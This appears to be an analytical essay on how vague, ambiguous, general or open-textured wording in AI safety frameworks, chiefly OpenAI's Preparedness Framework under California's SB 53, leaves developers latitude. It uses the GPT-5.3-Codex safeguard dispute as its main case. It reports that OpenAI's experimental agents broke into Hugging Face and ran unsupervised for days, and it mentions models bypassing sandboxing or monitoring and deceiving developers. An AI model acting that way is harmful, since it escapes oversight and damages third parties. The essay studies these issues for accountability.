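# Vagueness, Ambiguity, Generality and Open Texture in AI Safety Commitments

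## What the wording of a safety commitment can leave open

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of them into law.

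A framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements of what the developer will or will not do. A commitment usually has a trigger, which sets when it applies, often by naming a capability threshold, and a duty, which sets what the developer must then do or refrain from doing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists triggers and duties side by side in a table. One trigger is a model that can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For such a model, OpenAI must have security controls that meet a standard it calls High, and must have safeguards against misuse at the same standard before any external deployment. For models above a further threshold, called Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a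 Critical standard. These commitments are from version 2, published in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already replacing that version in August 2026, so anyone who quotes the framework should give the version.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. The 2025 text defines that threshold partly by a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Another company with the same test results and text might have judged differently.

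People who score frameworks try to measure how much the wording leaves open. They ask what the developer has committed to, and whether an outsider with the text and the facts could tell if it had kept its word. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review of version 2, makes the typical complaint that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. Formal rubrics score frameworks on the same concern.

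### Why the wording now has legal weight

California gave these texts legal force in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company is covered if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover.

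The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it leaves the content to developers. It sets no threshold and prescribes no mitigation. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". The developer therefore writes the rule that the state may later enforce against it, and the Attorney General cannot punish conduct as a breach of the framework if the framework's wording permits it.

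Two other provisions make wording more important. A developer may change its framework if it publishes any material modification within 30 days and gives a justification. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but the legislature exempted good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. A developer can presumably use that exemption more easily if its framework can be read in two ways.

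It can even be unclear which text counts. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The accompanying announcement (OpenAI, 2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, and as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. An Attorney General could argue that this definition covers both documents, and OpenAI could answer that it wrote only the newer one to satisfy the statute. A rater (a person or model that classifies or scores the text of a commitment) should at least record which document the commitment comes from.

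A developer's safety policies can also become an issue in court under laws other than SB 53. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when agents running on its experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cover of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Whether an allegation like that succeeds depends partly on what the policies rule out.

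### Four kinds, in one invented commitment

Four sources of room lie in the meaning of the words:

- Vagueness is having borderline cases, to which a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.
- Ambiguity is having two or more separate meanings, whether from a word, the sentence structure or an unclear reference.
- Generality is having one meaning that clearly covers many different things without choosing among them.
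- Open texture is the standing possibility that a case nobody foresaw will leave a so far clear term without a settled application.

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a company publishes this commitment:

> If a model solves 30 or more of the 50 problems in our hacking test, we will not release the model to customers until our outside auditor has signed an audit of the model.

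This text is precisely worded for a safety commitment. An outsider needs a test score, a release date and a signature date to check it.

Now suppose the company had instead written "if a model solves a large share of the 50 problems." A model that solves 48 has clearly solved a large share, and one that solves 3 has not. With 22 it is hard to say, even for someone who knows the score and what the words mean. The phrase is vague because it leaves open where the line falls between scores that trigger the audit and scores that do not.

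The commitment becomes ambiguous if we restore the number and change the end to "we will not release the model to customers without an audit signed by our outside auditor". On one reading, no customer gets the model until the auditor has signed an audit of it. On the other, the company refuses only customers that have no signed audit of their own. If a bank has passed the auditor's inspection but nobody has inspected the model, the company must turn the bank away on the first reading and may serve it on the second. Both readings are definite, but the sentence leaves open which one applies. The model is not a borderline case here, unlike a model with a score of 22.

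In the general version the company promises that "we will restrict customers' access to the model" until the auditor has signed. It could shut out every customer. It could admit only customers it has vetted, or let everybody in and cap each at a hundred requests a day. A competent reader will agree that each of these restricts access, so there is nothing to dispute about meaning, and a company that picks the cap has kept its promise in full. The promise leaves open which of many permitted actions the company takes. (At the edges "restrict" is vague too, since a company could set a cap so high that no customer ever reached it. Real phrases often combine kinds, but the hundred-request cap raises no such doubt.)

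The original sentence has open texture even without any changes. Suppose that when the company wrote it, everyone tested models one at a time. Two years later, the company sells a team of four models that pass work to one another. Each model alone solves 12 of the problems, and together they solve 41. It is unclear whether "a model" has solved 30 or more. Nobody had found the word "model" troublesome before, and the drafters had no view about teams that could settle the question. Someone now has to decide whether to treat the team as a model for the audit.

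### Who gets to choose

Latitude is the range of conduct that a text does not rule out, and discretion is the power of a particular person or body to choose within that range. The phrase "a large share" leaves latitude to release, without an audit, a model that solved 22 problems. The discretion belongs to whoever decides whether 22 is a large share, but the sentence does not identify that person or body. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, specifies that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Two frameworks with equal latitude can deserve different degrees of trust if one gives the choice to managers who want to release the product and the other gives it to an outside body.

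In law, a court usually makes the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes the 1951 English case *Garner v Burr*, in which a man put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. Parliament had made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces and that the coop could damage them.

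Legal philosophers disagree about what judges do in unclear cases. Some think the law gives judges discretion, in some or all borderline cases, to settle what it has left undetermined, while others think there is virtually always a right answer to find. This disagreement seems to matter little for safety frameworks. Even if there is a right answer about 22 problems out of 50, the company applies its own text first, usually in private, and a court will look at the answer only if somebody sues.

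### Permission and silence

A developer can also keep its options open in clear language. If the company in the example had written "we may delay the release", every reader would understand that it was free not to. A trigger such as "if we deem it warranted" is also clear. It depends on whether the company deems an audit warranted, which the company knows, even if whether the audit is warranted could be a hard question. Explicit permissions like these can leave more latitude than any vague term, and making the surrounding terms more precise would not reduce it.

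OpenAI's framework explicitly gives the company discretion in several places. Where the company determines that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor" that capability in one of two categories. Its leadership can also reject the advisory group's recommendations, and this power is clearly worded. It is harder to tell whether other phrases grant discretion. For example, OpenAI incorporates feedback from outside experts "where appropriate", and "appropriate" is an evaluative term, which means that applying it requires a value judgement. A reader could take the phrase as a standard that OpenAI might fail to meet, or as a polite way of writing "if we choose".

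A commitment also leaves latitude on matters it doesn't address. The invented commitment covers release to customers, a word that plainly excludes staff, so the company's own staff could use the unaudited model from the first day. OpenAI's table requires safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model acting contrary to what its developer intends) before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability. The row for High biological and chemical capability lists no such requirement, but a second table lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response when a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category can also carry out long tasks without human direction. A rater therefore has to read the whole document before calling it silent, whereas a single clause is enough to spot a vague word.

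Silence is easiest to confuse with open texture, because in both cases something has happened that the drafters did not provide for. The attack on Hugging Face is a case of silence. It fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico's reporting, as relayed in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and later asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Under the statute, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injured nobody is definitely not reportable under that clause. (A separate clause, on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, leaves more room for argument.) The case of the team of four models, by contrast, had no definite answer.

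### One everyday word for all four

The distinctions come from the philosophy of language and of law. In *Vagueness and Law*, a collection of essays by philosophers and legal scholars, Keil and Poscher (2016) separate vagueness in the narrow sense from ambiguity, generality and open texture. Friedrich Waismann named open texture, and H. L. A. Hart brought it into legal theory. Keil and Poscher also list family resemblance concepts, whose instances have overlapping features but no single feature common to all (Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game"). The four kinds therefore do not cover every way language can be indeterminate.

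According to the same book, legal theorists had paid little attention to these differences and called them all "vagueness". People do the same in ordinary speech. A critic of the invented company could, in normal English, call "a large share", the dangling "without an audit" and the promise to "restrict" access all vague. The narrower terms can also be used loosely. When a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI disputed the allegation and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune*. In the strict sense, "ambiguous" means that the wording has at least two separate meanings, which a reader can check against the sentence.

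## Finding ambiguity: one phrase, two or more separate meanings

Anyone who calls a commitment ambiguous should be able to write out its two meanings and name a case where the two give different results. Knowing where second meanings usually come from makes this easier.

### Words, structure and reference

Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with more than one meaning. In "The board will table any objection from the safety team", an American reader will take "table" to mean "set aside", while a British reader will take it to mean "put up for discussion".

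A sentence is structurally ambiguous when each word is clear but the words can be grouped in more than one way. Suppose a company promises to pause training "if the model crosses our biology threshold and our hacking threshold or our autonomy threshold", and a model crosses only the autonomy threshold. The company must pause if the promise means "both biology and hacking, or autonomy alone", but it can continue if the promise means "biology, plus either hacking or autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that logicians prevent this with brackets, which ordinary prose lacks. OpenAI's drafters may have seen the danger, since they separate the alternatives in their thresholds with a capitalised "OR".

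Referential ambiguity arises when a pronoun or name could refer to more than one thing. In "if the board overrules the safety team, it will publish its reasons", the reasons could be the board's reasons for overruling the team or the team's reasons for objecting.

The standard legal example is *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), in which English buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called Peerless. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller's cotton came on the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one. The court found for the buyers without giving reasons, but lawyers have usually explained the result by saying that the two sides never agreed on a ship and so never had a contract. The name "Peerless" was ambiguous but not vague, because each reading picked out exactly one ship,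 and the judges could not have worked out from the word alone which ship was meant.

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a court had to decide what "chicken" meant in a contract. A Swiss company ordered frozen chicken from a New York seller, which filled part of the order with stewing birds, which are older and tougher. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying. The seller argued that it meant any chicken of the right weight and grade. Judge Henry Friendly found the word ambiguous and looked for other evidence. Federal poultry regulations counted stewing birds as chickens, and the contract price for the larger birds was below the market price of young ones, so the seller would have lost money by supplying what the buyer said it had ordered. Friendly held that the buyer had to prove that the contract used the narrower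 sense and had failed to do so.

### Two tests

In *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, Kennedy stresses that ambiguity and vagueness are distinct. In practice, though, people more often confuse ambiguity with generality, and linguists designed their tests largely to separate those two.

Zwicky and Sadock, in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975), start from the point that a sentence can fit very different situations without being ambiguous. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" can be true whether the sister is older or younger, and whether she is new to the job or has held it for years. It would be odd to give the sentence a separate meaning for each case. They conclude that being open to different understandings is necessary for a sentence to be ambiguous, but not sufficient.

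The first test is whether a sentence can be true on one reading and false on the other while the facts stay fixed. A quick way to check is to assert and deny the same words at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt", however, is a contradiction, even though some aunts are a mother's sisters and others a father's. Similarly, a board that set an objection aside without discussing it tabled the objection in the American sense but not in the British sense. But the company in the earlier example, which promised to "restrict" access and capped each customer at a hundred requests a day, can't truthfully add that it did not restrict access, on the ground that it shut nobody out. "Restrict" has one broad meaning that includes the cap.

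The second test is to make two parts of a sentence share a phrase and check whether each part can take a different reading. Zwicky and Sadock's example is "they saw her duck and her swallow". This can mean that they saw two birds or two actions, but nobody hears it as one bird and one action except as a joke. The shared words must have the same reading in both parts, which is evidence of ambiguity. Similarly, "the board tabled the objection and the budget" cannot mean that the board shelved one and debated the other. But "the first company restricted access, and so did the second" is true even if the first company shut everyone out and the second imposed a cap.

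Some people also argue that a phrase is ambiguous by adding words that bring out one of its readings. Zwicky and Sadock reject this as a general test. A speaker could say "a white sweater", but that doesn't make "She wore a sweater" ambiguous between white and coloured sweaters. Added words may select a meaning that was already there or supply information that was missing, and the longer phrase alone doesn't show which. A developer that calls text in its safety framework ambiguous will typically offer a longer version as clarification, but even if that version is clear, it doesn't show that the original ever had the same meaning.

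### Where the tests fail

The tests are weakest when one reading includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. Suppose I saw a male dog and Harold saw a female. "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true because both animals are dogs in the broad sense, so its truth doesn't show whether the word also has a male-only sense. Zwicky and Sadock think ambiguities of this sort are extremely hard to establish with any syntactic test.

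The two senses of "chicken" in *Frigaliment* are related in the same way, since every young chicken is also a chicken in the broad sense. The assert-and-deny test does a little better here, as "that dog isn't a dog, it's a bitch" makes sense, but only to people who already accept the narrow use. The Swiss buyer would presumably have accepted "this chicken isn't a chicken, it's a stewing hen", and the seller would have called it nonsense. The test takes the narrow use for granted, but the two sides disagreed about whether "chicken" had one, so Judge Friendly needed evidence from regulations and prices.

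The shared-phrase test can also miss an ambiguity when a word's senses are related. "Evaluation" can mean the activity of testing a model, the set of test questions, or the results. The sentence "the evaluation took three weeks and contains 400 questions" sounds fine, even though the first part describes the activity and the second describes the set of questions. Philosophers call this copredication. A rater who relied on the test would conclude that "evaluation" has one meaning, and could miss that "we will publish the evaluation" might promise the questions or only the scores. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* concludes that even if the tests survive such examples, they may be much harder to run than previously thought. Small changes in wording can also change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy marks "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with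 age" as odd, but accepts the same sentence with "still" and "although" added.

The tests can also indicate ambiguity where there is none. If James wants to meet a man who is tall for a philosopher and Jane wants to meet one who is tall for a jockey, "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" sounds odd. Most theorists would say that "tall" has one meaning here and that the standard for it shifts with context.

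Because the tests are so uncertain, the motive of whoever alleges an ambiguity deserves some attention. The philosopher Saul Kripke, quoted in the encyclopedia, called it "the lazy man's approach in philosophy to posit ambiguities when in trouble" and advised against positing one unless forced to. OpenAI was in some trouble when it called its own framework ambiguous, so the framework's text needs a close look.

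### One safeguard in OpenAI's table

The disputed words are in the row for High cybersecurity capability in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Among the safeguards for that row, OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". ("Large-scale" is vague, but nobody rested the dispute on that.)

The column to the left describes the risks. Its first paragraph is about attackers, who could use such a model to automate and scale up cyberattacks. The second opens with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". It warns that models that can bypass OpenAI's technical controls, such as sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) or monitoring, could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. Long-range autonomy is, roughly, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series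 of actions that adds up to a severe threat, such as a cyberattack.

Under the unconditional reading, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, whether or not it has long-range autonomy. Under the conditional reading, it needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy. If OpenAI widely used a model internally that had High cybersecurity capability but lacked long-range autonomy, without those safeguards, it would break its commitment only under the unconditional reading. If this is an ambiguity, it is a structural one, because it depends on how much of the text the qualifier "in conjunction with" applies to. Unusually, the qualifier would have to carry over from one table cell to the next.

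The best evidence for the unconditional reading is that the safeguard entry contains a condition of its own, "for large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't mention autonomy. The drafters could have added a condition about autonomy in the same place. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that covered systems crossing a High threshold must have robust and effective safeguards before deployment, and the threshold in this row concerns only cyber operations and vulnerabilities.

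The layout also allows something close to the shared-phrase test. The same column headings apply to every row, so the risk column ought to relate to the safeguard column in the same way throughout. In the High row for biology, the risk is that terror attacks by non-state actors become more likely and more frequent. That risk is the reason for the safeguards, and nobody reads it as a condition under which OpenAI owes safeguards only once it has found a terrorist group with access to the model. A reader who treats the risk column as a reason in the biology row but as a condition in the cybersecurity row has to justify the difference.

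Defenders of the conditional reading can point out that "in conjunction with" is conditional language and that the biology row has no similar phrase. They can also cite the heading of the safeguard column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If safeguards are meant to address particular risks, and the only misalignment risk in the row arises when a model is also autonomous, then a model without autonomy poses no such risk to guard against. OpenAI's process for choosing safeguards fits this reading, since the company first identifies the plausible ways a risk could come about in a given deployment and then picks safeguards for each.

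Their other support is Table 2, which covers capabilities that OpenAI is still researching. As mentioned earlier, its entry for Long-range Autonomy suggests a misalignment safeguards report for models that are also High or Critical in a tracked category. The drafters plainly did have the combination in mind here, and the cybersecurity row refers the reader to the section that contains this table.

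But the same entry can also count against the conditional reading. If autonomy plus any High capability already calls for a misalignment report, a cybersecurity safeguard with the same two conditions adds little. The two entries don't overlap completely, because the cybersecurity entry requires safeguards that meet a standard, while the other only lists a report as a potential response. Still, the unconditional reading gives the cybersecurity entry a clearer purpose, which is to require misalignment safeguards earlier for models that are good at breaking into computer systems.

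A third table lists claims that OpenAI might make to show that it has adequate safeguards against a misaligned model, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". So even on the unconditional reading, OpenAI could in principle have met its duty by arguing that the model could not act autonomously. It would have had to make that case in a Safeguards Report and satisfy its Safety Advisory Group that the risk was low enough. On the conditional reading, the duty never arises if OpenAI finds that the model lacks long-range autonomy. Much of the practical difference between the readings is therefore in how well OpenAI has to prove that a model lacks autonomy.

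The linguists' tests can't settle this because, as with "chicken", one reading contains the other. Anyone who meets the unconditional duty also meets the conditional one. On the wording alone, the unconditional reading seems clearly better supported, because it doesn't carry a condition from one column into another. The conditional reading is a reasonable guess at what worried the drafters, and a careful outsider had considered it long before OpenAI needed it.

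### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

That outsider was the blog AI Lab Watch. Its April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote said the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear". Another footnote compared the entry in Table 2 with the claim about lack of autonomous capability and called the result confusing. No model had yet reached the threshold, so the author had no release to attack or defend. The post is therefore the best evidence that the doubt was real and that OpenAI did not invent it later. It also shows that the problem was public for almost ten months before the text mattered.

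An ambiguity in OpenAI's safety framework mattered when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. This coding model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says in its introduction that this treatment activated "the associated safeguards". Much later in the report, a note explains that OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model needed safeguards. The "intended meaning" was that they are needed only when high cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

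An intention is weaker evidence of ambiguity than the note implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a variant of an example from Kripke, in which someone sees Jones raking leaves, takes him for Smith, and says "Smith is raking the leaves". The speaker has Jones in mind, but the name "Smith" does not acquire a second meaning. Similarly, OpenAI's drafters may have had the combination in mind but failed to write it down. That would be a drafting mistake in a clear text, not an ambiguity.

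Whether the old text was ambiguous matters because SB 53's rules on publishing and justifying changes apply only to material modifications. A note on the text's intended meaning only clarifies it if it was ambiguous, but narrows the commitment if it was clear and unconditional. In the second case, the developer would have narrowed its commitment in a system card, on the day it first needed the narrower version.

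Within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, alleging that it had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler had reached the same conclusion.

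The Midas Project also made an argument that does not depend on the wording. It said that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this capability and had to rely on substitutes. The other evidence in the card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, but the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

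OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It also lacked a reliable measurement of autonomy, but in that case it relied on having no evidence that the model had the capability. If OpenAI had applied the cautious rule to both, the conditional reading might well have required the safeguards too. The system card suggests that the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

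By July 2026 the choice of reading probably no longer mattered. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, and OpenAI was treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the attacking model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now". If days of unsupervised hacking count as long-range autonomy, both readings require the safeguards for large-scale internal use. An ambiguity leaves a developer a choice only in cases where the readings disagree, and those cases can disappear as models improve.

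### When the author chooses the reading

In *Raffles* and *Frigaliment*, judges with no stake in the outcome decided what followed from the wording. OpenAI chose between the readings of its own framework and released the model under the one it chose. The framework gives OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group the final say "in cases of ambiguity about whether a model is covered", but it names nobody to decide what a duty means once a model is covered. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a release.

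Government agencies are in a similar position when they interpret regulations they wrote. In *Kisor v Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable and reflect the agency's considered judgement, not just a convenient position in a lawsuit. A court applying that standard would be unlikely to defer to OpenAI's reading, since the company published it alongside the release that depended on it. The case binds courts reviewing agencies and has no direct bearing on private companies, but a company may also adopt a reading of its own commitments because it is convenient.

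In contract law, a court that has to choose between reasonable readings of an ambiguous term may prefer the one less favourable to the party that supplied the words, under a rule called *contra proferentem*. Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, for example, courts interpret any remaining uncertainty against the party who caused it. The drafter could easily have prevented the problem, and without the rule it could profit from unclear writing. Courts apply the rule most readily to insurance policies and other standard forms, where one side writes everything. They generally use it as a last resort, when text, context and evidence of what the parties meant have failed to settle the question.

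If it applied to the Preparedness Framework, the unconditional reading would prevail, and OpenAI would have had to show adequate misalignment safeguards before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company. The rationale fits rather well because OpenAI wrote every word, the public had no part in the drafting, and the company could have amended the text at any time after April 2025.

The legal basis is less certain. A safety framework is not obviously a contract, because nobody bargained for it or accepted it. An action under SB 53 would seek a civil penalty, and courts tend to want fair warning before they penalise anyone. With criminal statutes, they often resolve real doubt in the defendant's favour, the opposite of the result under section 1654. The fair-warning argument is less persuasive for a developer, which can hardly claim it had no warning of a rule it wrote. But the Attorney General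 would still have to prove the violation, much as the buyer in *Frigaliment* had to prove its narrow sense of "chicken". A court could apply the reasoning behind section 1654 without treating the framework as a contract, but it is hard to predict whether one would.

A developer that expects courts to read its ambiguities against it would also have a reason to write more clearly, but it could do so without promising more. For example, OpenAI could satisfy the rule by adding "only if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the cybersecurity row, or by replacing "require" with "may require".

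## Finding vagueness: terms with borderline cases

OpenAI could probably have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by stating in April 2025 which reading of its cybersecurity row it meant. The word "hardened" in the same table has only one relevant meaning, so a statement like that would not help. Two security engineers who know that meaning and have inspected the same server can still be unsure whether it is hardened.

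### Borderline cases

Philosophers often start from Paul Grice's definition, on which an expression is vague if there are actual or possible cases in which one does not know whether to apply it, and "one's not knowing is not due to ignorance of the facts". *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott 1997) adds that the doubt must not come from ignorance of the meaning either. "Bald" is not vague just because someone learning English is unsure whether it applies to a man with no hair.

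A rater therefore has to imagine having all the facts before calling a term vague. Lanius's *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* explains why, using the philosopher Roy Sorensen's distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. Suppose a judge sorts documents into relevant, irrelevant and unclear piles. The unclear documents that she can classify with more work are relative borderline cases. Those that stay unclear whatever she does are absolute borderline cases, and only they make "relevant" vague. Many doubts about AI models are relative. Nobody knows whether an untested model can solve "a large share" of 50 hacking problems, but a test will usually end the doubt. If the model solves 22, however, no further test will settle whether 22 is a large share.

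Almost any word has borderline cases if we can invent them. Even "solve" has some, such as a model that gets the right answer on half of its attempts. Lanius points out that words differ in how many actual borderline cases they have, though nearly all have endless possible ones. A rater should therefore ask how many borderline cases real models are likely to produce while the framework is in force.

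### The sorites argument

Vague words seem to tolerate small changes. A man with no hair is bald, and he would still be bald if he grew one hair. Endicott calls this the tolerance principle, and identifies vague words by whether they seem to follow it. Applying the principle repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap.

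OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "hardened targets". Engineers harden a system by making it more difficult to attack, for example by fixing known flaws and switching off services that nobody needs. Suppose, for simplicity, that all that matters is how long a team of expert attackers would need to break in. The argument then runs:

- (1) A target that takes 60,000 minutes (1,000 hours) to break into is hardened.
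- (2) If a target that takes n minutes is hardened, a target that takes n − 1 minutes is hardened too.
- (3) So, from (1) and (2), a target that takes 59,999 minutes is hardened.
- (4) So, from (3) and (2), a target that takes 59,998 minutes is hardened.
- And so on, down to:
- (60,002) So a target that takes 0 minutes is hardened.

The last line is plainly false, yet each step from (3) onwards follows by elementary logic. Few people would deny (1). That leaves (2) as the premise to reject, but anyone who rejects it seems to have to accept that there is a particular minute at which a target stops being hardened, and no engineer could say which.

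Endicott's legal version uses a British statute of 1994 that lets the police shut down night-time gatherings whose amplified music is likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. He imagines an organiser who is convicted for playing music at a deafening volume, then turns it down before his next rave by an amount too small for anyone to hear. If an inaudible difference can't separate guilt from innocence, the courts must convict him again, and they must keep convicting him after each such reduction, even when the music is too quiet to distress anyone. In practice some court will acquit him, but it will struggle to explain why it did so at that volume and not at the one before.

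A developer can make the same mistake in the other direction by concluding that this month's model is below a threshold because last month's was and this month's is only slightly better at hacking. A developer that always compared each model with its predecessor could keep concluding that its models were below any vague threshold, however capable they became. Endicott suggests thinking of a vague word as applying to whatever is sufficiently similar to its clear examples. On that view, the developer should compare each new model with a clear example of a model above the threshold.

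### Why the borderline zone has no clear edge

The problem remains if we sort targets into three groups (clearly hardened, borderline and clearly not hardened), because "clearly hardened" also tolerates small changes. If a target that takes 60,000 minutes is clearly hardened, one that takes 59,999 surely is as well, and the argument starts again. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Marmor (2018), in *Varieties of Vagueness in the Law*, prefers the term "fuzziness" of borderline cases because he doubts that there is a hierarchy of levels, but he agrees that this fuzziness always accompanies vagueness.

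This limits how exact a rater can be. Two careful raters who mark the point at which they begin to doubt whether a target is hardened will probably choose different points, even if neither has made a mistake. For the same reason, a developer can't remove every doubtful case by defining a vague word with "clearly" or "unambiguously". Such a definition moves the doubtful cases to a different place on the scale and may well reduce their number.

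### Several features and no exchange rate

Besides break-in time, real security engineers would judge hardening by whether anyone monitors the system, how much damage an intruder could do once inside, and how quickly the owner fixes new flaws. The philosopher William Alston distinguished vagueness of degree, where it is unclear how much of one feature is enough, from combinatory vagueness, where several features count and nothing settles which combinations suffice. His example of the second kind was "religion". Belief in gods, ritual and a moral code all count towards calling something a religion, but competent speakers can disagree about a movement that has ritual and a moral code but no gods.

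Endicott's example is "crowd", which depends on both the number of people and how tightly they are packed. If one gathering is larger and another is denser, there may be no answer to which is more clearly a crowd. "Hardened" is similar. Suppose one bank has fixed every known flaw in its servers but doesn't monitor them at night, while another runs older software but monitors it constantly. More accurate measurement won't show which bank is better hardened, because the disagreement is about how to weigh fixed flaws against monitoring. For the same reason, a numerical threshold helps only after somebody has decided what to measure.

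It is debatable whether this is strictly vagueness. Endicott thinks it is, because a sorites argument usually works here too. If a teaching job has shorter hours than a legal job but lower pay, we can raise the teacher's pay a penny at a time until teaching is clearly the better job, and no single penny seems to make the difference. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, distinguishes incomparability from vagueness, arguing that two things can be impossible to compare even when no sorites argument is available. A rater need not settle this question but should note which features are involved, since a redraft that specifies one number won't remove the rest of the doubt.

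### When people disagree about the standard

The duties attached to OpenAI's thresholds use an evaluative term instead, "sufficiently", which is like "appropriate". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it must also sufficiently minimize them during development.

Endicott calls words like these dummy standards. If you ask a friend to bring home "enough" bananas, you are asking the friend to choose a sensible number, without naming even a rough one yourself. Endicott compares three ways of deciding who may challenge a government decision in court. The English statute requires "a sufficient interest in the matter". Parliament could have written "a substantial interest", which would set a vague standard, or left the question "in the discretion of the court", which would set no standard. "Sufficient"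 falls between the two because it presupposes a standard without supplying one. Endicott adds that the three might have much the same effect in practice, since a sensible judge would weigh the same considerations under each.

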